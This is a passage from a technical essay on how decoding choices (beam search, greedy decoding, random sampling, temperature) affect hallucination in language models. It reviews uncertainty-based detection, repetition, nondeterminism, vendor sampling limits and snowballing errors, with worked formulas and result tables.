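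Using four models added 0.4 to 1.5 BLEU points, and replacing samples with beam search candidates added 3.2 to 4.3. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation and doesn't directly measure hallucination, but these results are a reason to doubt that candidates should always come from random sampling.

### The cost of repeated answers

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, estimate that checks of this kind often take five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. They also found that much of this computation is repeated. When Llama 2 answered the same question several times, more than 70% of the pairs of answers began with the same tokens, such as "The capital of Brazil is". A model computes the same next-token probabilities whenever the preceding text is the same, so a program can store and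 reuse them until the answers diverge.

This step does not change the output. To speed up generation further, Gao and colleagues also lower the temperature at tokens that add little meaning, so that answers share more of their wording. Together, the two steps made generation up to three times as fast without making detection less accurate. Using fewer samples also saves time. Manakul and colleagues found that the correlation between their scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when they used 4 samples instead of 20.

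*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check answers without random samples. A program picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer, writes a question about each, and has a model answer at temperature zero. If the original answer gives 1978, 1986 and 2006 as the years Argentina won the World Cup, and the model replies "1978, 1986 and 2022" when asked for the years, the program flags the dates. It also flags a fact if the model's probabilities for the new answer are too evenly spread.

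Changing the question can expose some of the same inconsistencies as changing the random seed. On one set of questions, a method that does this took an average of 3.8 calls to the model instead of SelfCheckGPT's 20, and 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4 with Llama 3.1. Across two models and four datasets, it was more accurate than the best version of SelfCheckGPT in three cases, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, it gives the same score on every run. Beam search worked slightly better than greedy decoding for answering the questions.

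### Drawing the candidates by beam search

Repeated sampling can also be a wasteful and unreliable way to measure uncertainty. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* reports that when a model gives short answers, 30% to 50% of its samples repeat an earlier one. The uncertainty estimate changes from run to run. In the paper's illustration, a model asked who sang "Thriller" names Michael Jackson in two of five samples, which suggests a confidence of 0.4. Beam search finds both "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson", whose probabilities add up to 0.58. If 0.58 is the true figure, five samples will name him at most twice about 35% of the time.

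The paper's remedy is to take the M candidates b₁ … b_M from beam search, which are always different from one another, and weight each by its probability:

wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ | x)

uncertainty of answer y = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y))

Here s is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1. On the birthday question, beam search with a width of 3 finds June 1 (0.38), May 1 (0.275) and May 2 (0.225), which have a total probability of 0.88. If s is 1 for the same date and 0 otherwise, the estimated uncertainty of May 1 is 1 − 0.275/0.88, or about 0.69. The true value is 0.725, so the error is about 0.04 on every run. An estimate from three random samples could only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, with a typical error of 0.26.

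Beam search has the smaller error when the probability it leaves out doesn't matter much. Write m for the total probability of the candidates, d for the difference in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside that set, and σ for the standard deviation of dissimilarity over all the model's answers. Beam search is then more accurate on average when

(1 − m) d < σ/√M

The paper also derives a simpler rule, that beam search is better whenever m is above 1 − 1/(2√M), but the derivation is mistaken because it replaces σ with its largest possible value, ½, when a guarantee would need the smallest. For ten candidates the threshold is 0.842, and with Gemma 3 4B, m exceeded this threshold on 22.7% of 2,000 trivia questions. Suppose the ten candidates hold 90% of the probability and all mean the same as the answer, while the other 10% all mean something else. Beam search then has an error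 of 0.10, and ten random samples have a typical error of 0.095, even though m is above the threshold.

The case for beam search therefore rests on the experiments. These scores show how well the uncertainty estimates pick out bad answers to reject, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They are averages over six sets of questions, with ten candidates per question:

| Model | Base, samples | Base, beam search | Chat, samples | Chat, beam search |
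|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

The gains are small, about the size of the margins of error (0.02 to 0.07), but beam search did better for all six models, and about five candidates gave most of the benefit. Beam search also raised semantic entropy's score on the Gemma base model from 0.401 to 0.472, though *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* uses slightly different entropy formulas for the two sets of candidates, which may account for some of the difference.

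The advantage disappears once answers reach about seven tokens, because longer samples seldom repeat each other. Most chat model replies are longer. The method also needs the model's probabilities, so it can't replace SelfCheckGPT where only the text is available.

These results seem to conflict with those of Daheim and colleagues, who found that beam search candidates from a single model were useless for deciding when to abstain. The length of the text is a likely explanation. When answers are only two or three tokens long, different candidates are often different answers. Daheim and colleagues were translating whole sentences, where beam search candidates tend to be the same sentence with a word or two changed, so they resemble each other whether or not the translation is right. Daheim and colleagues also gave every candidate the same weight, but this probably isn't the reason, because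 when *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* tested equal weights, the results were better in some cases and worse in others.

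## Why chat models sample instead of using beam search

If ranked paths help to control hallucination, developers could run chat models with beam search again. The objections involve the text that beam search produces, cost, training, and how people use chat models.

### Repetition in high-probability text

Beam search is based on the assumption that more probable text is better. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model without post-training. They used it to generate 5,000 passages, each continuing the opening of a web page for up to 200 tokens, and compared these with text written by people. They measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to each token. They also counted passages that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

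| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Greedy | 1.5 | 73.7 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 28.9 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2 |

The model gave the average token of human text a probability of about 1 in 12, compared with about 2 in 3 for beam search text. A better search wouldn't help, because beam search had already found text far more probable than anything a person would write. Wider beams produced fewer loops, but mainly because the passages got shorter. Given one prompt, about unicorns in the Andes, beam search with a width of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With a width of 64 or more, the model stopped right after the prompt.

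Loops form because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. Beam search favors probable text, so it tends to stay in a loop, while sampling can break the loop by drawing a less probable word. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less predictable than beam search output because people avoid stating the obvious and choose words that carry information.

Text produced by plain sampling, by contrast, soon stops making sense. Tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that the sampler picks one now and then. Chat models are fluent partly because their sampling is adjusted to exclude these tokens or make them less likely.

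### The most probable translation is often empty

A translation has to follow its source, so loops are less of a problem, but the most probable translation can still be bad. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the most probable translation with certainty. A text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so once a program has one finished translation, it can discard every partial text that is already less probable. This rules out almost all possibilities without scoring each one.

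They applied this to 2,169 English sentences and a standard model for translating into German:

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation (%) | Empty translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7 | 0 |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0 | 51.8 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the token that ends the text. This can happen even when the model gives ending at once a probability of only 0.001. A good 20-token translation in which each token has a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is lower. The problem gets worse as sentences get longer, and the most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. A larger and better model still gave its highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

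Beam search worked well in machine translation because it usually failed to find the most probable text. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compares beam widths for English-to-German translation. Quality peaked at a width of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. A common correction divides the log-probability by the length. On about half of the test sentences, exact search with this correction scored 36.4, beam search with it scored 36.3, and ordinary beam search scored 37.0. The correction keeps translations from becoming too short, but even with it, exact search did no better than ordinary beam search.

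Chat models can also give short replies, such as a refusal or a stock phrase, and a search for the most probable text could favour these just because they are short.

### Why the most probable text can be unrepresentative

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the goal of the search more than the model. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding looks for the most probable text. As an analogy, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss. Yet almost every real run has between 45 and 75 heads, so the most probable sequence is a poor guide to what the coin usually does.

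Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. The samples were close to human translations in length and word choice, while beam search outputs were usually shorter and matched human translations less well. For news text in English and German, the 1,000 samples together covered only 7% to 9% of the model's probability, and they included the beam search output for fewer than half of the sentences. For Nepali and Sinhala, where training data was scarce, they included it for only 5% to 8% of sentences. Empty translations were also rare, and when a sentence had any, they made up about one in 1,000 of its samples.

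None of this supports giving users a single random sample. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets, beam search 28.6, and minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 samples 28.8. Between English and German the gap was wider, with 23.6 for single samples, 34.4 for minimum Bayes risk decoding and 37.1 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz use sampling to learn about the model's distribution, and a separate rule to choose the answer. A chat model that returns a single sample has no such rule. But their samples came from the raw distribution, without a lower temperature or a nucleus cut-off, so a chat model's samples are probably not as bad as theirs.

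*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the most probable text is a poor target, but for a different reason. Eikema and Aziz stress how little probability that text has. But every long text has very little, including the good ones, so low probability can't be what makes a text bad. *Making the Most of your Model* instead asks what causes bad texts to be the most probable, and whether searching for probable text can still be useful. Eikema and Aziz themselves mention one cause, which Myle Ott and colleagues found in 2018. Some "translations" in the training data were just copies of the source sentence, so the model gave copies too much probability, and wider beams found them more often. A developer could fix that by cleaning the data and keep using beam search.

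### How far the objections apply to chat models

Chat models behave differently from GPT-2 and these translation models, which had no post-training. Shi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's chat version repeated itself much less than the base model, even with greedy decoding. They also compared the models on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of machine texts resembles human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. When continuing news articles, the base model scored 41 with beam search and 95 with temperature sampling, while the chat version scored 71 and 84.

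The gap disappeared when the chat version answered ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama-2-7B-Chat won 77.9% of the comparisons with beam search, 77.8% with temperature sampling and 78.0% with nucleus sampling. Repetition is therefore a weak reason to avoid beam search in a chat model today.

But beam search may not offer much in return. These are the percentages of school mathematics problems that the chat versions solved:

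| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.8 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.6 | 39.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 51.9 | 50.9 | 52.6 |

Beam search did clearly better for the two smaller models and slightly worse for the largest. Repeated sampling helped the smallest model more than beam search did, raising its score to 36.9% when the model answered each problem 20 times and a program took the majority answer. The two methods didn't use equal compute, since generating 20 answers takes more than a beam of width 4 or 8, the two widths Shi and colleagues tried.

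### Cost and streaming

A beam of width 5 requires five next-token predictions for every position in the answer. It also takes more memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, a program stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Paths can share the stored results for the prompt and any opening they have in common, but each needs its own after they diverge.

Beam search slows a busy chat service more than it slows a single request. Shi and colleagues ran one request at a time and found that beam search took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, with the ratio growing as the text got longer, while sampling took about the same time as greedy decoding. Running one request at a time leaves much of a graphics chip idle. A busy service fills that spare capacity with other users' requests, so each extra path in beam search takes capacity from another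 user's request. Reasoning models make the problem worse because they may write thousands of tokens before the reply begins.

Chat services also stream their answers, showing each token as soon as the model produces it. Beam search doesn't select its final answer until the search ends. On the birthday question, the leading path is "May" after one step and "June 1" after two, so a service that had already displayed "May" would have to replace it.

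A program could avoid this problem by showing only the opening that all the surviving paths share. This may work fairly well in long texts, since the paths often differ by only a few words, but the text would arrive late and in bursts. In the birthday example, the program couldn't show anything until the end.

### Training on sampled text

When developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, the model samples several attempts at each problem, and training favours the successful ones. This needs randomness, because identical attempts would leave nothing to compare. The standard method also assumes that the attempts come from the same distribution that training is adjusting.

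Small violations of that assumption can matter. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The program that sampled the model's attempts and the program that trained it computed slightly different probabilities. Without a correction for the difference, the model's performance collapsed partway through training. It improved smoothly when the researchers either applied the correction or made the two programs agree exactly.

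Beam search would depart from the model's distribution far more than this, so it is a poor fit for such training. A developer could still switch to beam search after training, but the model would then generate text in a way its training never covered. The experiment doesn't show whether the answers would get worse.

### What developers allow

Outside developers increasingly have no say in how the leading models decode. When Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, compared hallucination rates in long conversations, they set the temperature to zero for most models but had to leave OpenAI's GPT models at their default. They also kept Google's Gemini 3 at 1.0, quoting Google's advice that its reasoning is "optimized for the default setting" and that lower values may lead to "looping or degraded performance". (In their own check on two other models, temperature made almost no difference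 to hallucination.)

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so these settings are never available for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off. For GPT-5 models, the temperature was fixed at 1, according to an error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

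The same GPT-6 rule also removes access to token probabilities, which leaves outside developers with methods such as SelfCheckGPT that need only the text.

Anthropic's policy on sampling settings differs between models. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since Anthropic warned in its *Release notes* (2026) in November that text produced with non-default values might not carry the company's watermark. The Chinese company Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of Kimi K2.6, sets top-p to 0.95, and allows only one answer per request, so anyone who wants several samples has to send the prompt several times.

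None of these settings would switch on beam search anyway. A developer who wants it needs a model whose weights are available to download.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

Even at temperature zero, where a service allows that setting, the output often varies between runs, though in theory it shouldn't. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

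The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because 10²⁰ + 0.1 rounds to 10²⁰. If it subtracts first and adds 0.1 last, the result is 0.1.

Repeating one calculation on the same chip normally gives exactly the same result, including the same rounding error. But the number of other requests to the server varies. The server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. When traffic changes, the order of the additions changes too, which alters the last digits of the token probabilities.

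Rounding errors this small can change a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost tied, so they could not reverse a choice between May at 0.50 and June at 0.40. But a long answer takes many steps, and if one near-tie goes the other way, all later predictions are based on different text. Beam search can have the same problem because it also ranks candidates by these probabilities.

Horace He and colleagues removed the variation by making the program add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, which helps explain why services don't normally do this.

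### Where beam search still fits

Holtzman and colleagues distinguish open-ended writing from tasks that transform an input, such as translation and summarisation. Beam search has long been the usual method for these transformation tasks, and it still does well on them. Shi and colleagues tried 14 decoding methods on the Llama-2-7B base model, and beam search had the highest BLEU score in three of four translation directions. From German to English it scored 30.1, against 28.6 for temperature sampling and 22.7 for nucleus sampling. Beam search is also still useful for very short answers, where its candidates give better estimates of uncertainty than random samples do.

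Chat requests include all of these tasks. A user may ask for a translation, then a date, then a story. A service could in principle choose the decoder to suit each request.

To justify beam search for general chat, a developer would have to show that a current reasoning model makes fewer false statements with it than when the same computation is used to sample several answers and choose among them. The test would need replies of ordinary length, and it would have to count true statements as well as false ones, since a search that favours short texts can reduce errors just by producing fewer statements. Shi and colleagues' experiments come closest, but they used Llama-2 models, which don't reason at length before answering, and they compared decoding methods using the best settings for each method on each task. Developers of a chat service can't tune the decoder that way because they don't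 know in advance what users will ask.

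## Why a remedy built for beam search does not work on a single sampled answer

A chat service that has to sample could try applying Xiao and Wang's uncertainty penalty to the one answer it draws. Wan and colleagues, who retested the penalty on dialogue, write in a footnote that it can't be applied to other decoding methods because it was designed for beam search, but they don't explain what would go wrong. A few lines of algebra show why they are right about a single sampled answer, and also that their claim is too strong for sampling in general.

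### How the penalty cancels

Write c for the prompt and the answer so far, p(c) for the probability of that partial answer, and u(c) for the uncertainty of every step up to and including the next one. If beam search extends c with a token v, the new path scores

log p(c) + log p(v | c) − λ u(c)

Only the middle term depends on v, because uncertainty, as Xiao and Wang acknowledge, is a property of the context.

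To sample with these scores, a program has to turn them back into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total over all tokens w:

p(c) p(v | c) e^(−λu(c)) / Σ_w p(c) p(w | c) e^(−λu(c)) = p(v | c)

The factors p(c) and e^(−λu(c)) are the same for every candidate token, so they cancel, and the sampler draws from the original distribution whatever the value of λ. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling don't change this, because the penalty doesn't alter the order of the tokens or the ratios between their probabilities. A penalty on epistemic uncertainty cancels too, because the disagreement among five models also depends only on the context.

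Suppose an answer begins with token A (probability 0.5), token B (0.3) or one of many others that play no further part. After A, one token has a probability of 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each. After B, one has 0.95 and five others have 0.01 each. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the two leading answers compare as follows:

| | A, then its top token | B, then its top token |
|---|---|---|
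| Probability | 0.35 | 0.285 |
| Score without the penalty | −1.05 | −1.26 |
| Entropy at the second step | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| Score with the penalty | −1.87 | −1.39 |

(The first step adds the same penalty to both, so the table omits it.) Beam search with a width of 2 returns the answer beginning with A if there is no penalty, and the one beginning with B if there is.

Once a sampler has drawn A, the penalty multiplies the weight of every next token by e^(−0.5 × 1.63), or about 0.44. The top token falls from 0.7 to 0.31 and each of the others from 0.01 to 0.0044. Dividing these weights by their total, 0.44, restores the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.01. If the thirty unlikely tokens are all false, the sampler still has a 30% chance of writing one. That chance would have been 5% after B, but the penalty couldn't steer the sampler towards B at the first step either, because A and B followed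 the same context and so received the same penalty.

One could avoid the cancellation by penalising each token for its own improbability, −log p(v | c), whose average is the entropy. Each token's score is then (1 + λ) log p(v | c), and sampling from these scores is ordinary temperature sampling with T = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, the temperature is about 0.67 and A's lead over B at the first step grows from 1.7 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, which is the opposite of what the penalty did in beam search.

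### Why greedy decoding fails too

The penalty has no effect on greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding isn't random. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every candidate, which doesn't change which one is highest, so greedy decoding picks A and then A's top token for any λ. Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of 1, and the penalty starts to matter at a width of 2, when the program can compare two different contexts.

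The penalty therefore can't improve a single answer with no alternatives. It needs competing paths, but these can be random. A program could sample five complete answers and rank them by their penalised scores, much as Wan and colleagues rank sampled replies by other measures of certainty. In the example, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of the five answers would begin with B.

Even with rival candidates to compare, the penalty can't separate a true token from a false one at the same step, because both have exactly the same entropy. Entropy is more useful for finding where a hallucination begins. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied answers from four chat models in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. A randomly chosen first token of a hallucinated passage had higher entropy than a randomly chosen supported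 token nearly 80% of the time. For later tokens in the passage, the figure was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The signal was also strongest at the start of the mistake in van der Poel and colleagues' summaries.

Suppose a model is unsure where someone was born. Once it has written "She was born in", the penalty is the same for every city. Beam search can return a sentence that doesn't mention a birthplace if such a sentence is still among its paths, which helps explain why the penalty tended to remove details. A sampler that has written those four words has to name a place or finish the sentence awkwardly without one.

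### What exact sampling would require

There is a distribution that would carry the penalty over to sampling. It gives each complete answer y the probability

q(y) = p(y) e^(−λu(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y′) e^(−λu(y′)) over every possible answer y′. An answer that passes through uncertain steps becomes less likely, and nothing cancels, because different answers have different total uncertainties.

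A program drawing from q one token at a time would multiply each candidate token's probability by the average of e^(−λ × later uncertainty) over all the ways the model could finish the answer after that token. In the two-token example, only one uncertain step remains, so this average is 0.44 for A and 0.87 for B. The weights become 0.22 and 0.26, and B's share of the answers beginning with either token rises from 37.5% to 54%. The sampler would still choose A in 46% of those cases, whereas beam search always returns B.

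The calculation is easy here because the answers are short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding the entropy that follows each candidate requires evaluating 50,000 contexts, and looking one token further requires 2.5 billion. Computing the exact factor for a long answer requires evaluating every possible continuation.

The same obstacle arises without any uncertainty penalty. The birthday example showed that lowering the temperature at each step isn't the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers, and Karan and Du (2025) prove this in general in *Reasoning with Sampling*. For each possible next token, low temperature adds up the probabilities of all the continuations and then raises the sum to a power α. Sharpening whole answers instead raises each continuation's probability to the power α before adding them up.

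On the birthday question with α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives May a weight of 0.50² = 0.25 and June 0.40² = 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives May 0.275² + 0.225² = 0.126 and June 0.38² + 0.02² = 0.145. June now has the larger weight because it has one very likely continuation, while May's probability is split between two. To avoid summing over all possible answers, Karan and Du use an approximation that repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft.

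Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different problem in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They want the entropy of a model's own text to match its average error in predicting human text, so they adjust each candidate token by its future entropy, the entropy of everything the model might write after choosing it. Future entropy differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel. They prove that the method would work if a program could predict future entropy accurately, but they call it impractical. It needs a separate predictor for every step and every token in the vocabulary, each trained on many sampled continuations.

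### How small risks add up

Sampling also exposes long answers to risks that are negligible at any single step. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in 500 tokens is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Yann LeCun used this kind of calculation in 2023 to argue that models which write token by token are doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that it can also support optimism. Under the same assumptions, a model has an even chance of making no errors over ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is its accuracy per step. That is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%.

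Greedy decoding avoids one version of this risk. If the false tokens at a step have a total probability of 0.1% and the most likely token is true, greedy decoding never picks a false one, while plain sampling picks one about once in a thousand times. A nucleus cut-off would also remove those false tokens. The risk remains at steps where a false token has a large share of the probability, and at some of those steps it is also the most likely token.

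The steps aren't independent, for several reasons. Some tokens carry much more risk than others. A name or a date can be false, but the second half of a common word is almost never in doubt. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a formula with two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower rate, e_non. Uneven risk alone changes little. If 25 of the 500 tokens have an error rate of 2% and the rest have none, the average is still 0.1% and the chance of an error is 40%. The formula matters more if key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, as Arbuzov and colleagues suggest. At the same 2% error rate, a 1,000-token answer has a 64% chance of containing an error if it has 50 key tokens, but a 45% chance if it has 30. Their evidence combines earlier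 studies, and nobody has measured all the quantities in the formula on one benchmark. Their estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key also comes largely from work on which tokens depend on distant context, and those aren't necessarily the tokens prone to factual error.

False tokens also come in runs. In Snel and Oh's data, the median hallucinated passage was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. Suppose 0.1% of all tokens are false and they occur in runs of seven. A 500-token answer then contains 0.5 false tokens on average, or about 0.07 runs, so only about 7% of answers contain any error. If the 0.1% instead counted only the tokens that start a new error, the figure would be 39%.

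The risk of hallucination per token can change as the text gets longer. Cao and colleagues had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. The entropy per token of the models' own text rose as the text got longer, although the models predicted human text equally well or slightly better at later positions. On articles and stories, entropy rose at nearly the same rate in large and small models. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning reduced the entropy but made the models worse at predicting human text. These results suggest that assuming a fixed risk per token is too simple, although entropy doesn't directly measure false statements.

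### How a first mistake produces others

A plain sampler also cannot remove a wrong token after choosing it, so the token stays in the context for everything that follows. Beam search can remove a wrong token by dropping the path that contains it, and PINOCCHIO can do so by backtracking.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether this leads models to make false statements that they would otherwise reject. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, asking whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Such questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered "yes" or "no" with their first token more than 95% of the time. The explanation came afterwards and had to fit the answer. For example, when GPT-4 wrongly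 said that 9677 isn't prime, it claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677.

The researchers then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4 replied that 13 is not a factor of 9677. They call such a claim a snowballed hallucination, because the model can recognise it as false but makes it anyway to support an earlier mistake. The version published in 2024 added Llama-2-70B-chat. All of these results are averages over the three kinds of question, with greedy decoding:

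| Model | Wrong answers (%) | False claims the model later rejected (%) | Wrong answers when told to think step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1 | 67.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 66.7 | 93.7 | 66.9 |

The middle column may overstate how much the models knew, because every explanation tested contained a false claim, so a model inclined to answer "no" would do well. Still, these errors differ from the unknown birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory, where the model has no information to draw on.

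Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 didn't help. Each model's average error rate stayed within about four percentage points of its rate under greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues didn't test top-k or nucleus sampling, but they expected no benefit from either, since both only concentrate probability on the tokens that commit the model to an answer.

In 2023 they thought that beam search might help. If some paths began with the right answer, or put off answering, they might eventually become more probable than a path that began wrongly and needed a false explanation. The researchers couldn't check this because OpenAI's service didn't offer beam search. For the 2024 version they tested it on the Llama model with a width of 10. The percentages of wrong answers were:

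| Questions | Greedy | Sampling, T = 0.9 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 49.6 | 62.8 | 35.2 |
| Senators | 53.0 | 53.4 | 73.0 |
| Flights | 97.4 | 85.8 | 91.8 |
| Average | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |

Greedy decoding and beam search each got exactly 1,000 of the 1,500 questions wrong. Beam search did better on primes and worse on senators. The correct answer was "yes" for every prime question and "no" for every senator question, so both changes could simply mean that the model said "yes" more often, not that it handled arithmetic better.

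A false explanation may lower a path's score less than the conjecture assumed. After the model has said that a number isn't prime, one would expect a pair of factors next, and a false pair can be as probable as any other. Snel and Oh's finding that later hallucinated tokens hardly stand out is consistent with this. The test used plain beam search on one model from 2023, so it doesn't show what an uncertainty penalty would have added. But it is evidence that keeping several paths isn't enough to prevent a snowballed hallucination.

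### Models that revise their own reasoning

The last column of the first table suggests a different remedy, letting the model work on the problem before it answers. This made a large difference for the two OpenAI models and none on average for Llama. But when Zhang and colleagues combined three problems in each question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were wrong more than half the time even when told to think step by step.

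Current reasoning models check and correct their own reasoning without being prompted to. The sampler still can't delete a false step from the context, but the model can write that the step was wrong and continue from a corrected one. It can also propose two answers within one text and compare them. This restores some of the competition between paths that a single sample lacks, although the comparison depends on what the model has learned to do, and no decoder computes a score for each path.

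Sinha and colleagues tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. Without reasoning, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models stayed about equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

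The reasoning models may have been protected mainly because they worked on each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models without reasoning, so this doesn't show that the reasoning models found and corrected the mistakes. Asking models without reasoning to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Other results show that self-correction can fail in long contexts. *Reasoning Shift* found that long additional input made reasoning models check their work less often. Adding the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of their reasoning improved their answers to olympiad mathematics problems, but it helped more without the long input. In longer conversations, models that take a wrong turn don't recover, according to a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon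 Reliability* (2026). *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes training models to erase faulty steps from their context.

Revision works best when the model can recognise its mistake, as it can when it gives wrong factors for 9677. If it has never learned a person's birthday, comparing May 1 with June 1 gives it no new information.

### Why one check doesn't cover the next run

A developer might test a prompt, get a true answer, and approve the prompt. With sampling, the next user who sends it may get a different answer. Wan and colleagues sampled twenty replies from GPT2-small for each prompt and ranked them by mean log-probability. The top-ranked replies were faithful 98.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for single samples. Ranking could help only because the same prompt sometimes produced both faithful and unfaithful replies.

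Repeating the test helps, but it takes many runs to rule out a small risk. If 5% of the answers to a prompt are false and 20 users each ask once, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them receives a false answer. To be 95% confident that the rate of false answers is below 5%, a developer would need 59 true answers in a row. For a rate below 0.1%, the developer would need 2,995.

Beam search and greedy decoding return the same answer to the same prompt, apart from the small rounding differences described earlier. One check therefore covers nearly every later run, though a false answer that the check misses will reach everyone who enters that prompt. A small change in wording requires a new check with any decoder, and chat users rarely word a question the same way. A service that samples has to check each answer as the model produces it, and if it streams the text, the user may read a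 false statement before the check finishes.

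## Remedies that work inside a sampler

A service can also act earlier, by changing how the sampler chooses tokens. Xiao and Wang's penalty had no effect on a single sampled answer because it lowered the probability of every candidate token by the same factor. A remedy avoids that problem if it excludes some tokens, changes the relative probabilities of tokens, or runs several samples side by side and weights them differently.

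### Allowing fewer tokens later in a sentence

Nucleus sampling uses the same cut-off p throughout a text. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at the start. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but few continuations are true after "Samuel Witwer's father is". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p from token to token. For the t-th token of a sentence, the cut-off is

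pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

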